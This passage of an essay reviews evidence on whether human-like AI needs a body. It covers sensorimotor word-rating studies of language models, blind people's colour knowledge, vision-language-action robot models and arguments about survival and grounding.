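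The evidence on Medlock's doubt about transferred learning is therefore mixed. A network can learn a usable model of part of the world from text and other sequences, and GPT-3 could apply what it had learned to new tasks. Whether a network's model is coherent depends on its training data, and researchers have to check case by case. A person who knows a city's streets can usually find a way around a closed road, even though their knowledge also has gaps.

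### How far off was human-level AI?

In 2017, Medlock called human-level AI very far off. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

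ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Medlock's concern because it tests how well a system copes with something new. It puts the player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard setup.

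In mathematics and in learning the rules of an unfamiliar game, machines took less than a decade to do what Medlock had called "very far" off. Neither result involves handling physical objects, and neither shows that a machine can do everything a person can.

These results provide little evidence about what models can learn from text alone, because the leading models of 2026 also train on images and act in digital environments. The evidence on text comes from GPT-3 and Llama-2, with Othello-GPT as a simplified case. The newer models do help test whether a body is necessary, since they have no limbs and nothing they must do to stay alive.

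Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that such a system could be fully intelligent. They say an agent learns about causes by acting and seeing the results, which it can do on the internet as well as in a kitchen. They regard survival as one very difficult, long-lasting goal, which a hard enough task in a rich enough digital environment could replace. They concede that digital environments may in practice carry too little information, and they expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems. The results of the following November came from digital systems, which suggests that Ma and Narayanan conceded too much.

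Ma and Narayanan also allow that physical intuition may require a body, but they say that intelligence does not require physical intuition. Medlock doesn't have to accept this, because he was writing about human-like intelligence, which includes knowing how a cat is about to jump.

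## What do senses and robot bodies add?

Medlock would expect a model that has never had a body to know little about how a cat's fur feels or how people move their arms to lift a cat. Psychologists can check this against ratings from thousands of people, who scored how strongly they connect ordinary words with each sense and each part of the body.

### Rating words by smell, touch and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, put the same questions to four language models and compared the answers for about 4,442 words. They asked, for example, how exciting the word "flower" is, how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and how much by moving the torso. (The original question was how much "you" experience it, but ChatGPT kept answering that it had no biological body.)

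GPT-4's ratings of how good or bad a thing is had a correlation of 0.93 with people's, where 1 means that both rank the words in the same order. The correlation was 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hands and arms, two of the bodily dimensions where models did well. GPT-4 did less well on another emotional dimension, reaching only 0.64 for how exciting or calming a word is.

People also disagree with each other, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed among themselves. The table gives the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less closely.

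| Type of dimension | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor, such as emotion, size and concreteness (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues also compared which words each system treats as similar, such as whether it places "pasta" closer to "noodles" than to "roses". Movement was clearly the weakest area for the two OpenAI models, while the two Google models did about equally badly on movement and the senses. People may write less about how they move, in which case fuller descriptions would help. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved, as Medlock's account suggests. The ratings are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

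GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images as well as text, and this seemed to help. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly each dimension correlates with vision in people's ratings. The correlation is strong for how easily people can imagine a thing, and almost absent for taste. Its strength accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and about 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than vision, and OpenAI has not published enough about its training for anyone to isolate the cause. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performs about as well as GPT-4, so better training on text may explain much of the improvement. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found no significant advantage for models with vision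 on more than 1,700 questions about sensory knowledge.

### Better ratings without new senses

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. Before this training, the model's visual ratings correlated at −0.08 with people's, even though it can process images. On 1,572 words not used in this training, the overall similarity between the model's ratings and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724.

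Another copy of the model was trained only on Dutch words and only on the six senses. It reached 0.577 on the English words, and its ratings of movement improved from 0.105 to 0.345. The extra training therefore taught the model something more general than a list of answers.

This probably does not amount to grounding. The new data were numbers that people had typed, so they gave the model no link to perception or movement. Coelho Mollo and Millière could still allow that the model gained referential grounding, because they think human feedback can tie a model's internal states to the world. But such gains may be narrow. Wu and colleagues trained a third copy on multiple-choice questions about sensory knowledge, and it became no better at rating words on five of the eleven dimensions. A general grasp of sensation should have helped with both answering the questions and rating the words.

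### What blind people know about colour

People born blind lack one sense but have a body and usually all the other senses. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a study in which Judy Kim and colleagues asked 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people about the colours of everyday things. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, and thought this less likely for two books. Both groups also reasoned in much the same way about invented objects from an imaginary island, so the blind participants had learned more than separate facts about familiar things.

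Many people born blind also associate red with heat and blue with cold. Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan suggest in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* that blind people learn this from language.

Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, used almost the same rating task as Xu and colleagues. They asked 17 people who had been blind from an early age and 17 sighted people how others experience the things named by 100 Dutch nouns. The average visual rating was 4.09 out of 5 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Word by word, though, the groups agreed less about vision than about any other sense, with a correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.94 for smell. Blind participants rated perfume as much less visual than sighted participants did, perhaps because they had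 little experience of the packaging. They also gave higher ratings for touch, which may partly make up for the lack of sight.

Language can evidently teach people a lot about a sense they lack, but this doesn't show that it could teach as much to a system with no senses at all. Blind people have other senses, which give them a large "toehold" in the world, to use Bender's term. A blind person who reads about the shape of a cat, for example, may already have held a cat.

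Text-only models have done less well with colour. *Statistical or embodied* compared GPT with colour-seeing adults, colour-blind adults and painters. Colour-seeing and colour-blind participants linked abstract concepts to very similar colours. GPT's choices were consistent but quite different from theirs, and it often failed to explain them coherently. Painters were the most likely to draw on experience of colour to understand new metaphors. The model was GPT-3.5, according to Stanford (2025), so the result may not extend to later models. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, GPT-4's colour ratings correlated strongly with people's, but that test did not ask it to explain metaphors.

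Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) argue in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that if language already carries a lot of sensory information, none of these comparisons can cleanly distinguish what people learn through words from what they learn through their senses.

### What comes to mind

In a rating task, the question names the sense or feeling, so the ratings cannot show whether a model would have mentioned it unprompted. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into sensorimotor experience, emotions and internal states, social matters, and verbal associations, then compared how often models and people gave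 each kind of answer for each noun.

Across 293 nouns, the best model had a correlation of 0.37 with people, while two groups of people would have an estimated correlation of about 0.97 with each other. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. The models produced more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. They mentioned sensorimotor experience about as often as people did, but for different words. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

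The results changed when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models to rate 751 nouns directly on 14 dimensions, including colour, emotion and movement. The best model scored 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. The models therefore contain much of the relevant knowledge, but when they answer freely, they don't use it as people do.

The figures for people compare group averages, so one person's answers would also fall short of 0.97. But the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people, which suggests a real difference and not just noisy answers. The models included GPT-5.4 and others that process images, so seeing pictures doesn't remove the difference.

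The shortage of emotions and internal states fits Medlock's view better than the results on the senses do, because Damasio traced reason to the regulation of the body. Chlapanis and colleagues blame training on text prediction for the excess of verbal associations. Another possible cause is that companies train chatbots to answer impersonally. A model that lists unusual properties of "justice" won't necessarily reason badly about it.

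### How a robot model works

A vision-language-action model begins as a model trained on pictures and text. Its developers then train it to output movements. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, describe one that controls a simulated robot with two arms and a mobile base. They built it on π0.5, a model that the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025. It works in a loop:

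1. Cameras on the robot's head and wrists take three pictures, which the model converts into tokens, just as a language model does with text.
2. A vision-language network combines the pictures with the task and the positions of the robot's joints.
3. A smaller network, the "action expert", uses the result to plan the next 30 steps of movement. Each step consists of 21 numbers that control the base, torso, arms and grippers.
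4. The robot moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the process repeats.

The action expert learns from recordings of a robot under human control. During training, the developers mix a recorded movement a with random noise ε:

x = tε + (1 − t)a

The mixture x is pure noise ε at t = 1 and the recorded movement a at t = 0. The network receives x, t and the camera data, and learns to predict ε − a, the direction from the movement to the noise. To produce a new movement, it starts with noise and takes small steps opposite to the predicted direction. Engineers call this method flow matching.

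Google's RT-2 showed in 2023 that pretraining on the web could help a robot handle objects and surroundings that its robot data had not included. It represented movements in the same form as text, and was trained on web images and robot recordings together. In these unfamiliar conditions, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, RT-1. It could also choose a rock as an improvised hammer. In 2025, π0.5 tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to it. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from the same year, learned mostly from internet video, and needed only a little robot video before it could plan how to pick up and place objects in an unfamiliar laboratory.

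Long household tasks are still hard for robots. Larchenko and colleagues entered a contest with 100 of them, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The score for each attempt was the share of its goals that the robot met. Their model averaged 0.392, even though its training data included 200 demonstrations of every task. Missed grasps were one problem, and the team wrote a rule to detect them. Their submission, which also used a different kind of controller on some tasks, scored 0.446 and fully completed 27.3 percent of attempts.

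### Which way does the benefit run?

The other controller was OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra. Astra inspected the scene and moved the robot by calling software tools, and it began each attempt with a saved copy of its own practice session. On 14 tasks it averaged 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the vision-language-action model. Larchenko and colleagues chose those tasks because Astra had done better on them in trials, so the scores don't establish which controller is better overall. Still, a model whose abilities come mainly from text, images and digital work got much further with some housework than a model trained on about 1,950 hours of robot demonstrations.

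Medlock's argument also predicts a benefit in the opposite direction, that experience with a body improves a system's general understanding. There is little evidence of this so far. When Google trained its PaLM-E models on robot tasks in 2023, the smaller ones lost much of their language ability, while the largest kept nearly all of it but did not thereby show a gain in understanding. Larchenko and colleagues replaced written instructions with a learned code for each task, and deleted all but 256 of the 257,152 entries in the model's vocabulary table. Their robot can put food in a fridge, but it can't be questioned in words to find out whether it learned anything about fridges from the work.

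However, these robots are a weak test of the prediction. A child who is awake twelve hours a day reaches 1,950 waking hours in less than six months. The simulated robot had cameras and information about its joints but no sense of touch, and it copied movements that people had chosen instead of exploring for itself. Beaulieu and Kriegman acknowledge that a machine may learn about cause and effect faster if it can choose what to observe, but they add that a system without a body could learn the same things from a large enough set of recorded observations.

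### Does survival matter?

None of these robots has a metabolism to maintain, so they can't test Medlock's suspicion about survival.

Ma and Narayanan treat survival as one demanding goal among others. They define intelligence as being motivated, predicting, understanding causes and learning from experience. To be motivated, a system needs a way to tell better situations from worse ones, and living things get this from the need to keep their bodies stable.

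Their example of a system with a different goal is a software agent that has to earn a certain amount of money online by a deadline. It might sell code fixes or data processing, compare what each brings in, and drop whatever pays badly. A human helper sets the goal and transfers the money, but the agent has to come up with the ideas. They consider its symbols grounded because results outside the agent determine whether a plan was good.

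Their definition leaves out emotion, consciousness and the ability to set new goals, which they see as parts of human intelligence that other intelligent systems could lack. Medlock could therefore accept much of their argument and still think their agent falls short of human-like intelligence.

The best reply is still one that Beaulieu and Kriegman gave in 2023, three years before Ma and Narayanan's paper. A programmer can make a phone beep when its battery is low, but if the battery runs out, the phone will work just as well after someone charges it, whereas an animal that runs out of energy dies. Beaulieu and Kriegman argue that because of this, an organism can develop a way to sense heat or light if it affects its survival. An image classifier will never become sensitive to heat unless its designers plan for that, even if sensing heat would help it classify pictures. On this view, the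 need to survive helps determine which senses and goals a system has, while an online agent is limited to the inputs and actions its engineers allow.

They cite an experiment by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask, who grew metal circuits in a solution and gave more energy to those that responded to vibration. The circuits became sensitive to sound, although Pask had not designed any part to detect it. But Pask decided which response to reward, so even here a person set the goal.

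The reply is better at explaining how a species could acquire new senses than at explaining intelligence within one lifetime. People who need to detect radiation build a Geiger counter rather than grow a new organ. A software agent that writes its own tools can extend its abilities in a similar way, though Beaulieu and Kriegman would answer that its designers still decide what it may change. They also think a program that cannot move through space might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking robot, so they don't insist on flesh or movement.

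A direct test would give the same problems to two similar machines, only one of which had to keep itself running or break down permanently. Beaulieu and Kriegman mention robots that recover from damage and robots made of living tissue, but say these machines generally do not act to get what they need to keep running.
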